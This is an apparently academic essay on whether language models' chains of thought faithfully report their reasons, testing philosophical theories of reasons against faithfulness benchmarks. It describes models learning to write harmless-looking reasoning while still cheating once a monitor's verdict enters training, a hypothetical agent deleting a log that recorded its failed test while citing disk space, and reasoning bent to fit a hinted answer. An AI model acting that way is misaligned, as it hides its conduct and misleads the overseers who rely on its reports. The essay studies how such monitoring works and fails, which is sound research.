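A model asked whether 105 is prime writes that 5 divides it because it ends in 5, and that 3 divides it because its digits add up to 6. Suppose both sentences contribute to the final "no", either would have been enough, and with neither, the model would have said "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such overdetermination to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle one would hold it up. It says that someone with two such reasons bases her belief on both, as long as neither contributes to the belief by a deviant route.

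If a researcher deletes either sentence alone, the answer is still "no", so a test that deletes one sentence at a time will count both as idle. All four accounts count both as reasons. A causalist has to admit this error, because both sentences are causes and the test wrongly assumes that removing a cause always changes the effect.

Deleting both sentences solves the problem for 105, but the method soon becomes impractical for longer chains. A chain of 30 sentences contains 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations. Deleting both also doesn't show that the model used both. Suppose it relied only on the fact that 5 divides the number, and would have used the digit sum only if the sentence about 5 had been missing. Every deletion would give the same result as if the model had used both. A causalist would say that the model had one reason in this case, while a doxastic theorist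 would still say it had two, and neither could determine from any combination of deletions whether the model had used one sentence or both.

### A cue that changes how the evidence looks

A model reads a report on a house fire and has to say whether the fire began in the kitchen or the garage. The burn marks are deepest beside the cooker, but investigators also found a petrol can in the garage. When the question lists the garage first, the model focuses on the petrol can and answers "garage". When the kitchen comes first, it gives more weight to the burn marks, writes that they are deepest beside the cooker, and answers "kitchen". Suppose that the burn marks do lead it to answer "kitchen", and that in other reports too it treats deep burning as evidence of where the fire started.

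The biasing-feature test counts the chain of thought as unfaithful because the order of the options changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention the order. But on all four accounts, the burn marks are the model's operative reason and the order is a background cause. Schlosser argues in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* that subliminal influences can explain what someone does but are clearly not considerations in the light of which she acts. So a causalist must also admit that the test misclassifies this chain. Anyone who agrees with Barez and colleagues that explanations should be complete can still object that the chain leaves out something readers need, but not that it gives the wrong reason.

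The LessWrong post suggests how a cue could work like this. In its illustrative numbers, a sentence favouring one answer has a 5% chance of appearing at each point in the chain without a hint and a 10% chance with one. If the chances are independent, at least one such sentence will appear in 64% of 20-sentence chains without the hint and in 88% with it. The model might have written any of these sentences anyway, so a reader has little to notice. In informal tests, smaller models asked to find the flaw in biased chains found nothing wrong. Frontier models often agreed with the faulty reasoning, even though they could easily answer the same question on their own. A chain can therefore give the model's reason correctly and still be part of how a cue led it to a wrong answer.

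It matters that the model relies on burn marks in other reports. If it counted them as evidence only when they pointed to the first room in the list, it would be hard to say it accepted them as evidence at all.

### An answer copied from the text

A model is answering a multiple-choice question about which of Mars (A), Jupiter (B) and Earth (C) has the shortest day. It writes "Jupiter is the furthest from the Sun, and planets further out turn faster, so the answer is B", and then answers B, which is correct. Suppose it wrote "B" in its reasoning only because B was the answer to the previous question in the prompt, and the final answer just copies this letter. Without a chain of thought, it would have answered C. The argument itself doesn't affect the answer, and the model doesn't accept it. If someone asks about Neptune, the model answers that Neptune is further out than Jupiter but turns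 more slowly.

A researcher who replaces the chain with three dots sees the answer change from B to C and scores the chain as faithful. The change shows that the answer depends counterfactually on the text, but not that it depends on the argument in the text. Here the argument didn't affect the answer and the model doesn't accept it, so it isn't the model's reason on any of the four accounts, and even causalists must admit that the score is wrong.

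If the researcher made a more selective edit, changing "furthest" to "nearest" but keeping the letter, the model would still answer B. The test result therefore depends on which words the researcher edits.

Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to a question about the perimeter of a triangle. A model may copy this line into its last step and conclude that the perimeter is 32 cm. An editor who corrected the step to 30 would probably see the conclusion change too, and conclude that the step mattered. But although the step is written as a sum, the model didn't get 32 by adding up the sides.

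If the model had accepted its argument about Jupiter, causalists would still say that the argument wasn't the reason and non-causalists would say that it was, just as they disagree over 91. The three-dots test would then give the result that non-causalists consider correct, but only by accident.

### Arithmetic made to fit a hint

The one real case comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. As a hint, the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

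The researchers traced which of the model's internal features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) had contributed to the 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model wrote a calculation that ended in that answer instead. On a similar problem with a square root that the model could calculate, the suggestion did not change its final answer.

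If the chain doesn't mention the hint, the biasing-feature test counts it as unfaithful, and this time the test is right. The case works as a control, because an account of reasons that approved of this chain would be a bad account. Each of the four can reject it, though some need more care than others:

- A causalist can say that the model got 0.8 from 4, so it didn't reach 4 by way of 0.8. A crude causal test might miss this. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well continue to 3, and the edit would seem to show that the calculation determined the answer.
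- Tolliver's doxastic theory requires a person to believe the reason. The model would have written a different cosine for a different hint, so it doesn't seem to believe that the cosine is 0.8.
- Swain's theory is in danger of approving the chain. If the hint had been missing, and the model had somehow arrived at both 0.8 and 4 anyway, the 0.8 might have produced the 4. This is the difficulty that Tolliver raised with the pendulum, whose period the student had worked out from its length. Swain can reply that the model never held the 0.8 as a belief, so it had no such reason to begin with.
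- On the context-placing view, the user's suggestion makes better sense of what the model wrote than the calculation does, because the calculation changes whenever the suggestion changes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the internal states of several families of models, across several datasets, to detect motivated reasoning. The probes could predict it before the model had written anything, and could identify it even where the chain of thought gave little sign of it. But they describe motivated reasoning as a shift towards a hinted answer, with a chain of thought that rationalises the answer and doesn't acknowledge the hint. A model that reported the burn marks after the order of the options had influenced it might also fit that description. A probe that predicts this label can show that the hint will matter, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model will make up a step,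 as with the cosine, or report evidence that it accepts.

### The effect on a headline figure

| Case | Test and its verdict | Causal | Counterfactual | Doxastic | Context-placing | Who must say the test is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91, answer memorised | Truncation: unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Non-causalists only |
| 105, two sufficient reasons | Deleting one sentence: unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Everyone |
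| Fire, order of options | Biasing feature: unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Everyone, unless a faithful chain must also be complete |
| Jupiter, copied letter | Three dots: faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Everyone |
| Cosine, bent arithmetic | Biasing feature: unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | No one |

Only the error about 91 requires non-causalism. A researcher who is certain that reasons are causes still has to deal with the other three.

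Suppose that a cue changes a model's answers to 100 questions and that 75 of the chains of thought don't mention it. Researchers would usually report that 75% of the chains are unfaithful. Suppose also that 30 of those 75 state considerations that the model accepts and applies elsewhere. If the cue was only a background cause in those 30 cases, and a faithful chain can omit background causes, then those 30 are faithful and the unfaithful share falls to 45%.

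A causalist can't remove all 30 without knowing more. Suppose that in 10 of them the cue fixed the answer directly and the accepted considerations did nothing, as with the memorised answer about 91. The causalist would then remove only 20:

| View | Chains counted as unfaithful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful chain discloses every important cause | 75 | 75% |
| Background causes may go unmentioned, and reasons must be causes | 75 − 20 = 55 | 55% |
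| Background causes may go unmentioned, and reasons needn't be causes | 75 − 30 = 45 | 45% |

In this example, whether reasons are causes makes a difference of 10 percentage points, while whether explanations must be complete makes a difference of at least 20.

The corrected figure could also be wrong in either direction. Some of the 25 chains that mention the cue might dismiss it even though it decided the answer. And if researchers judged acceptance too leniently and wrongly approved 9 of the 45 remaining chains, they would report 36%. Zaman and Srivastava also think this kind of test overstates unfaithfulness, but they didn't measure whether models accept the considerations their chains state, so their results can't replace the invented 30 with a real number.

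### Could the model have argued for either option?

The fall to 45% depends on treating the stated considerations as the model's reasons. A serious objection to this is that language models can argue fluently for almost anything. The model that blamed the kitchen could have written an equally good paragraph about the petrol can if it had been going to answer "garage". If the burn marks needn't have caused anything, it is hard to see what makes them the model's reason rather than just something it could say for that answer.

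This is Davidson's challenge again. Fritts explains that a non-causal account has to connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does as well as with what she ought to do. This connection is harder to establish for a language model than for Ana, because Ana had only two thoughts about hoovering, while a model can produce supporting considerations on demand.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that when a model explains an earlier output, it just runs again and predicts more text. It doesn't look up the parameters or internal activity that produced the output, so its explanation has no special authority. He calls such explanations "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications", and thinks the same is true when a model gives its answer and explanation together.

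Sarkar's argument is convincing about mechanisms, but he also notes that people rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms when they explain themselves. Ana can say why she hoovered without knowing anything about her neurons. A model's inability to describe its own parameters therefore doesn't show that it has misreported its reason. The argument is also weaker for a chain of thought than for an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the chain first and can use it to reach the answer. But non-causalists can't rely on this difference if they don't require the model to use the chain.

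Someone could reply that people can often argue for either option too. According to *Beyond Rationalism* (Bridges 2023), the philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person choosing what to do normally finds more than one option supported by reasons, with none supported more strongly than the others. Someone who orders tea because it is refreshing might as easily have ordered coffee because it is strong, and refreshment would still be her reason for ordering the tea. This reply applies better to requests for advice, where a model may have good reasons for several recommendations, than to the fire, which started in only one place. Someone who thought the evidence for the kitchen and the garage was equally strong should say that she doesn't know where the fire started.

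### Endorsement as an answer

A better reply is that a model can write an argument without endorsing it. Endorsing it means accepting a consideration as a good reason and standing by it when challenged or in other cases. The model could write that planets further out turn faster, but it abandoned the claim as soon as Neptune came up. It does stand by burn marks as evidence about fires. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses a standard of this kind from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, and has to repair or withdraw what she said if they conflict. Muhammad asks whether a short answer from Claude Sonnet about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends meets this standard or only reads as if it did.

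A model can agree that a consideration is a good reason without taking it as a reason. Schlosser describes George, who is disposed to agree with racist claims because of his upbringing but rejects them whenever he thinks about them. George doesn't take those claims as reasons. Schlosser therefore suggests that taking something as a reason involves being disposed to offer it when asked for a justification. But he recognizes that this isn't enough either, because a person may offer a consideration only because she knows that others accept it, and never rely on it in her own reasoning. Language models seem especially likely to do this, since developers train them partly to give answers that people approve of.

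So endorsement has to include relying on the consideration in other cases, and the only obvious way to check this is with a causal test. A researcher would move the burn marks to a different room in other fire reports and see whether the model's answers change. A non-causalist who appeals to endorsement therefore accepts that a reason must be the kind of consideration that affects the model's answers, and disagrees with the causalist only about whether it must have affected this particular answer.

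A machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block could pass every such check and still accept nothing. It stores a suitable response to every possible conversation of a limited length, so it could defend any consideration and apply it consistently without having weighed anything. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates that for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, the machine would need $10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. No real model works this way, so if a model applies a consideration consistently to many new cases, it probably has a general mechanism for handling it. Its consistency is then evidence of the mechanism, but a causalist will say that what matters is whether the mechanism was at work in this case.

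Endorsement also can't settle which of two endorsed considerations was the model's reason. Ana endorsed both of hers. Suppose the fire report adds that a neighbour saw smoke coming from the kitchen window first. The model accepts both the smoke and the burn marks as evidence, but writes only about the burn marks. If the smoke alone led it to answer "kitchen", a causalist can say that it gave the wrong reason. Someone who relies on endorsement has to say that both were its reasons, or that there is no fact about which one was. Endorsement therefore rules out arguments that a model writes but doesn't endorse, but it doesn't answer the question Davidson asked.

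This limits what we can conclude from the 45%. Option order can't be a reason to blame the kitchen, so it doesn't compete with the burn marks as the model's reason. An answer key does, because a model that accepts burn marks as evidence presumably accepts answer keys too. If the cue in all 100 questions had been an answer key, endorsement wouldn't show that the model's reasons were the stated considerations rather than the key, so endorsement alone wouldn't justify removing the 30 chains.

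Doxastic theories in particular face a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Schaffer's "debasing demon", which leaves a person's beliefs true and her reasons good but makes each belief rest on something that doesn't justify it. Many researchers worry that language models similarly write a good argument but base the answer on something else. If approving of the argument were enough to make it the model's reason, this worry would make no sense for any model that approved of its own arguments. The worry does seem to make sense for such models, which counts against the simplest doxastic theories.

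### Can a model treat anything as a reason?

So far we have assumed that models can accept considerations as reasons. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if a person wrote what these models write, we would assume that she wanted to help and believed that her words expressed what the other person wanted to know. This leaves open whether we should assume the same about a model. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies his distinction between influences and operative reasons to machines. A machine's programming and surroundings explain why it behaves as it does, but we still need to know whether it can act in light of considerations it takes to favour the action.

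One approach is to look for the states that acting for a reason seems to require. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions by considering their internal representations and dispositions to act. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers more narrowly whether a model's outputs fit together well enough for us to predict them by attributing beliefs to it. Attributing beliefs wasn't useful for describing early models, but it predicts the behaviour of highly capable ones well. The paper doesn't claim to settle what a belief is, but this kind of coherence is relevant to endorsement. If a model's answers didn't fit together in this way, it would make little sense to ask which considerations it stood by.

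*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. Its deliberately weak standard requires only that an agent could recognise a sufficient reason to act differently in at least some other situation, and would then act on that reason. The paper argues that a model couldn't handle demanding conversations without tracking what its users want, and suggests that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own. But a detective can work out a murderer's reasons and act on that knowledge without sharing them. The weak standard is also about what a model can do in general. The model that had memorised the answer about 91 responds to factorisations when it considers 119, but this leaves open whether the factorisation of 91 was its reason for answering "no".

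Other philosophers doubt that any test of the model alone could settle the matter. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes sceptics who think that current systems act in accordance with reasons but not for them. The paper's own view, which draws on Brandom, is that taking part in giving and asking for reasons is a standing people confer when they hold one another to account, rather than a capacity a system has or lacks. This may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't help much with faithfulness. People could give the same standing to a model that uses the arguments it writes and to one that copies a letter, and a reader would still want to know which was which.

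Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only match patterns to deep disagreements about language and cognition. If the sceptics were right that models only match patterns, and models had no operative reasons, the tests would still be wrong about 105 and Jupiter, because we can describe both errors just by saying which sentences affected the answer. But nobody could defend the chain about 91 by saying that the factorisation was the model's reason after all. The fire example would also look different, because there would be no distinction between a reason and a background cause, only between influences that the text mentions and those it leaves out. The invented figure would then go back up to 75%.

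## The case for causal tests, and tests of whether a model stands by its reasons

The best argument for causal tests doesn't depend on causalism. People usually read a chain of thought for a practical purpose, and for some purposes it hardly matters whether the model has operative reasons in a philosopher's sense. An engineer who wants to know why a driverless car failed to stop, or a supervisor who wants to catch an agent cheating, needs to know what made the system act.

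### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues build this need into their definition. For them, a faithful explanation is a simplified but correct causal model of the computation behind the answer, and it has to meet four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If a researcher can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
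- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, and not on something the reasoning covers up, such as an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses all the critical causal factors.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

If a model has memorised that 91 isn't prime and writes "91 = 7 × 13, so no", its chain of thought is sound but fails the other three conditions, because the answer came from memory alone and the chain omits that fact.

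Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also count it among four conditions that they call jointly necessary. Taken literally, that would mean a model could never faithfully report its own fallacy. If a model decides that 91 is prime because it is odd, an overseer would want to read "91 is odd, so it's prime." It seems better to treat soundness as a separate virtue that only some readers need.

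The relevance condition also requires more than causalism does. Barez and colleagues accept that models often have several internal routes to an answer, but conclude that a written step fails the condition if removing it changes nothing. By that standard, neither of the two sentences showing that 105 isn't prime would be relevant, even if both contributed to the answer. The definition therefore requires that removing a step change the answer, but a causalist can deny that removing a cause always changes the effect.

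### Prediction and oversight

Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust this chain of thought will debug the wrong fault. An empty road would be a good reason to drive on, but knowing this doesn't help the engineers find the misclassification and protect other cyclists.

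Misconduct raises the same problem. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file and explains that the disk is nearly full. This is true, and in other tasks the agent deletes large files for that reason. This time, though, it deleted the file because the log recorded a test it had failed. A doxastic theorist might say that disk space was one of its reasons. The supervisor would still want to know about the failed test, whichever theory of reasons is correct.

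This argument shows that some readers need to know the causes, but not that reasons are causes. It also doesn't always support the demand for completeness. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can catch misconduct as long as the chain reveals some sign of bad intent, even if it leaves out much else. They describe research in which Bowen Baker and colleagues found that chains of thought could reveal models cheating on their tasks. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave.

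The survey by Barez and colleagues classified 21.7% of papers as relying on chains of thought in this way. It covered the 1,000 most recent papers up to June 2025 that mentioned the technique in their abstracts. GPT-4o rated each paper on a five-level scale. It classified 18.6% as treating the chain as an account of the model's internal process in their methods, for instance by reading chains to diagnose errors, and another 3.1% as relying on it for safety or deployment. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13).

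The overall figure is probably too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o had put 10 papers in the top two levels that the person hadn't. Most of these used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that the chains reveal how a model reasons. A random sample of 100 should contain about 22 papers that GPT-4o puts in those levels, so nearly half of its positive labels may be wrong. Unless GPT-4o also missed many papers, the true share could be closer to 12%, which would still be more than a hundred papers.

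*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model can correctly predict a person's decision and give a plausible reason for it without identifying the cause. For example, one part of a system might predict that a woman will refuse a gamble, and another might write that she dislikes losses, without either having identified why she refused. Wang would credit the system with prediction and with producing a rationale, but not with explaining her decision. For that, researchers would have to say what the account is meant to be right about, such as her preferences or what she paid attention to. They would also need evidence that a system that only writes plausible rationales couldn't have supplied. The argument concerns models' accounts of human choices, but it also applies to their accounts of their own answers, because a system that predicted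 answers and wrote rationales separately could still produce a correct answer with a convincing chain of thought.

Researchers can look for better evidence inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five open models answer questions directly and again after writing a chain of thought, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features that roughly correspond to concepts, they identified the features active in both runs at the point of answering. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

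$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removing the shared features}).$$

Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the runs barely predicted how far the probability fell. When overlap was above the median, the fall was also above the median only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Finding the same concepts behind the reasoning and the answer is therefore weak evidence that those concepts cause the answer.

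A truncation test would count all of these chains as unfaithful. The internal test can count some of them as faithful, which would be correct if the model had found 7 × 13 before writing anything. But because the researchers examined the model at the point where it answered, some of the shared features may represent the answer itself rather than a consideration that led to it.

### Checking an argument

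Some readers want to learn about the subject and have no interest in the model. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof wants to know whether a theorem is true. If each line follows from the earlier ones, the proof establishes the theorem regardless of how the model came up with it. She therefore needs the proof to be sound, but doesn't need it to meet the three causal conditions.

Barez and colleagues consider a medical version of this reply. A model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar examples in its training data, but explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation can still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that the explanation could also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

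Whether the objection succeeds seems to depend on the kind of argument. A valid proof remains valid whatever it leaves out. But a legal argument can cite real precedents, interpret each one reasonably, and still mislead because it omits a later decision that went the other way. A lawyer who checks only what is on the page won't discover the omission. If she knew that the model had chosen its precedents to suit the outcome its user hoped for, she would know to look for others. So the causal history of a legal argument can matter even to someone who cares only about the law. Even without knowing that history, she could search for contrary decisions or ask a colleague to argue the other side.

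Barez and colleagues similarly point out that we can check what human experts say against official documents and other direct evidence, whereas many users of chains of thought don't check them against anything. The reply is strongest for readers who do check. It also covers only the answer they checked. A mathematician who has verified one of a model's proofs has no grounds for accepting its next theorem without reading the proof.

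### What readers assume

Readers may not separate these purposes. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) distinguish explaining why a system did something from justifying it, and ask what people understand from explanations. Drawing on psychological research, they argue that people make sense of behaviour by attributing to the agent an internal representation of its situation. "The man robbed the bank because he needed money" describes how he saw his situation. An illness he had to pay to treat would explain why he needed the money. A faulty alarm would explain why he succeeded, though it would not have affected his intentions.

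People also apply this scheme to things other than people, including simple moving shapes. In one experiment that Jacovi and colleagues cite, both computer-science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, and did so more strongly when the explanation was in ordinary language.

Readers also fill in what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model classifies a cat in a picture as a carnivore and writes "because it has whiskers". A reader will probably assume that the cat's whiskers led the model to its answer. But the model may have mistaken blades of grass in the background for whiskers. If so, it will also classify other animals in long grass as carnivores, which the reader won't expect.

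Jacovi and colleagues ran no experiment of their own on readers and don't discuss chains of thought, but their argument seems to apply at least as well to text that looks like someone thinking aloud. Non-causalists may be right that "because it has whiskers" could state a reason without describing a cause. But if the argument does apply, they have a practical problem, since most readers will take the phrase as describing what caused the model's answer.

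Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the expectations it creates don't conflict with what the system later does. They don't require the explanation to be accurate about the system's inner workings, though accuracy can help. One way to look for conflicts is to have someone read the explanation and predict the system's answers to new questions.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

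Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use it both to score chains of thought and to train models to write better ones. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question $x$, the first model's chain $r$ and its answer $y$. It then predicts what the first model will answer to a changed question $x'$. If $g$ is the prediction and $y'$ the actual answer, then

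$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x, r, y, x') = y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For comparison, the simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the chain. The difference in accuracy shows how much the reasoning helped.

Hase and Potts change the questions in two ways. In the first, they remove a cue, such as a professor's opinion, from the original question. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for instance about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or about the least of something instead of the most. They keep only the related questions that the simulator and the tested model answer differently, so the simulator can't do well just by giving its own answer.

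Hase and Potts have the model rewrite each unsuccessful chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. They then train it to produce text more like the successful chains and less like the failures. For questions with cues, the rewritten chain includes an explicit statement that the cue influenced the answer. They penalise the model for giving readers the wrong idea about whether it relies on a cue, not for relying on one.

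On questions with cues, the method worked well. Success was scored by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognised by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then taking the square root. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Predictions made without the chain hardly improved, so the gains came from the reasoning text. The method largely failed for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. With those cues, the score for the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

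One of Hase and Potts's examples shows what the training changes. A woman describes eating the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The model is asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and the cue is a remark that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but didn't say that it made any difference. It reasoned that eating the donut was perhaps rude but minor, and answered no. (Hase and Potts say that this chain doesn't mention the opinion, but it does.) After training, the model wrote that people typically judge such disregard unacceptable, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

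The second chain is more useful to someone predicting how the model would answer without the remark, but it is less clearly a better account of the original answer. The user's opinion may have made the offence seem minor to the model, just as the order of the options made the burn marks seem more important in the house fire case. If so, the first chain gave the model's reason and left out a background cause. The training rewards the model for writing as though it had reached the opposite verdict and then deferred, and may even have taught it to decide that way. When the prompt contains a cue, counterfactual simulation therefore rewards something close to the completeness that Barez and colleagues want.

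The related questions come closer to testing endorsement, because they change what the reasoning is about. On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets, it rose only because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, which covered logical entailment and judgements about justice, the reasoning itself helped the simulator more, and its contribution to accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points to 2.4 on one set and 3 on the other.

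Before training, reading the model's reasons on those two sets improved a simulator's predictions by only 1.5 points over seeing the answer alone. The model might not have stood by those reasons in related cases. Or the simulator might have failed to work out how they applied, which is quite possible because Hase and Potts had selected questions on which the two models disagreed. They also saw no transfer between the two kinds of question, so a model that had learned to admit the influence of cues didn't become better at giving reasons that carry over to other cases.

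### Consistency as well as influence

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, keep the question fixed but add a condition that isn't about causes. Their benchmark contains 7,186 problems in subjects from programming to law, each paired with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. A model first solves the problem normally and then solves it again with the flawed argument placed at the start of its own reasoning. It counts as faithful on that problem only if two conditions hold:

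- Stance consistency: in both runs, the reasoning and the answer take the same position throughout, or the model identifies what was wrong with the earlier text when it changes position.
- Causal influence: adding the flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both.

They score only the problems on which the flawed argument opposes the model's position in the first run, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be ambiguous.

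Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The most common cause was that the model changed its position after receiving the flawed argument without explaining the change. Lack of influence was a secondary cause. Models were faithful on 24% of programming problems and 28% of mathematics problems, compared with 70% of legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to abandon a local error to make progress in mathematics or code, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas a legal question allows several defensible positions.

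Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful results in two families of models, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Han and colleagues point out that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers and the right format, not coherent reasoning. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness once they allowed for differences between models and tasks.

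The influence condition has the same problem with corrected mistakes. Suppose the flawed argument is that 91 must be prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. The model replies that this overlooks 7, that 7 × 13 = 91, and that the answer is still "no". It has identified the flaw, so it is consistent. But its conclusion and answer are the same as in the first run, so under the definition the reasoning has no causal influence and the result is unfaithful. The scoring rule of Xiong and colleagues handles this case better because it gives credit for openly rejecting a planted step.

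A non-causalist could drop the influence condition and keep the consistency condition, but a model that had settled on its answer in advance could easily satisfy that by writing a consistent argument for the answer. To endorse a consideration, a model must stand by it in other cases, and Han and colleagues don't vary the case.

### Do such tests escape causalism?

Suppose two models both say 91 isn't prime. The first is the model that memorised the answer but treats factorisations as reasons elsewhere. The second writes "9 + 1 = 10, which isn't prime, so 91 isn't prime", and this bad argument does produce its answer. But when asked about 73, whose digits also add to 10, the second model ignores the digits and correctly says that 73 is prime.

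| | Edit the reasoning about 91 | Ask about other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer, factorisation written | Same answer, so unfaithful | Answers fit the stated reason, so faithful |
| Digit sum produced the answer once | Answer changes, so faithful | Answers don't fit the stated reason, so unfaithful |

Editing the text tests what produced this answer. Changing the question tests what the model is disposed to accept, so a doxastic theorist will prefer that test for the first model. Causalists disagree about the second model. On Turri's theory, for example, the digit sum probably isn't its reason, because an argument that the model uses once and ignores the next time hardly manifests a cognitive trait. So some causalists also need to know how a model handles other cases.

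Tests that change the question therefore don't assume that the reason caused this particular answer, but they still depend on causation more generally. Suppose a model decides loan applications by postcode but cites the applicant's income. Income and postcode are correlated in most real applications, so a simulator that relies on the stated reason will predict the decisions well. To expose the problem, a researcher would have to change the income while keeping the postcode the same, which is a causal experiment. It would show whether income affects the model's decisions in general.

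A test that uses a simulator can also reintroduce the assumption that removing a cause changes the effect. Suppose a professor's opinion and the model's own knowledge of chemistry both lead it to answer B, and either would have been enough. If the chain mentions relying on the professor, the simulator may predict a different answer when the professor's opinion is removed. The model still answers B, so the chain scores 0 for mentioning one of the model's actual reasons. The chain could avoid this by explaining that the model's knowledge of chemistry was enough on its own, but that requires more than honestly stating one reason.

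A researcher can often avoid this difficulty by changing the question to keep the stated reason and remove the alternatives. For example, the last digit of 105 and the sum of its digits are both reasons to say it isn't prime. 115 also ends in 5, but its digits add up to 7, which isn't a multiple of 3. The digits of 111 add up to 3, but it doesn't end in 5. If the model finds the right divisor each time, and does the same for many similar numbers, it evidently accepts both as reasons. But the researcher still can't tell whether both influenced its answer about 105.

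That may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer, but it matters to the supervisor whose agent deleted a log. The agent would pass a test of endorsement, since it regularly deletes large files when disks are full. To find out why it deleted this log, a researcher could rerun the task with the disk just as full but with no failed test in the log. If the agent reliably keeps the log over repeated runs, the failed test made the difference, and the supervisor has good evidence that the stated reason wasn't enough to explain the deletion.
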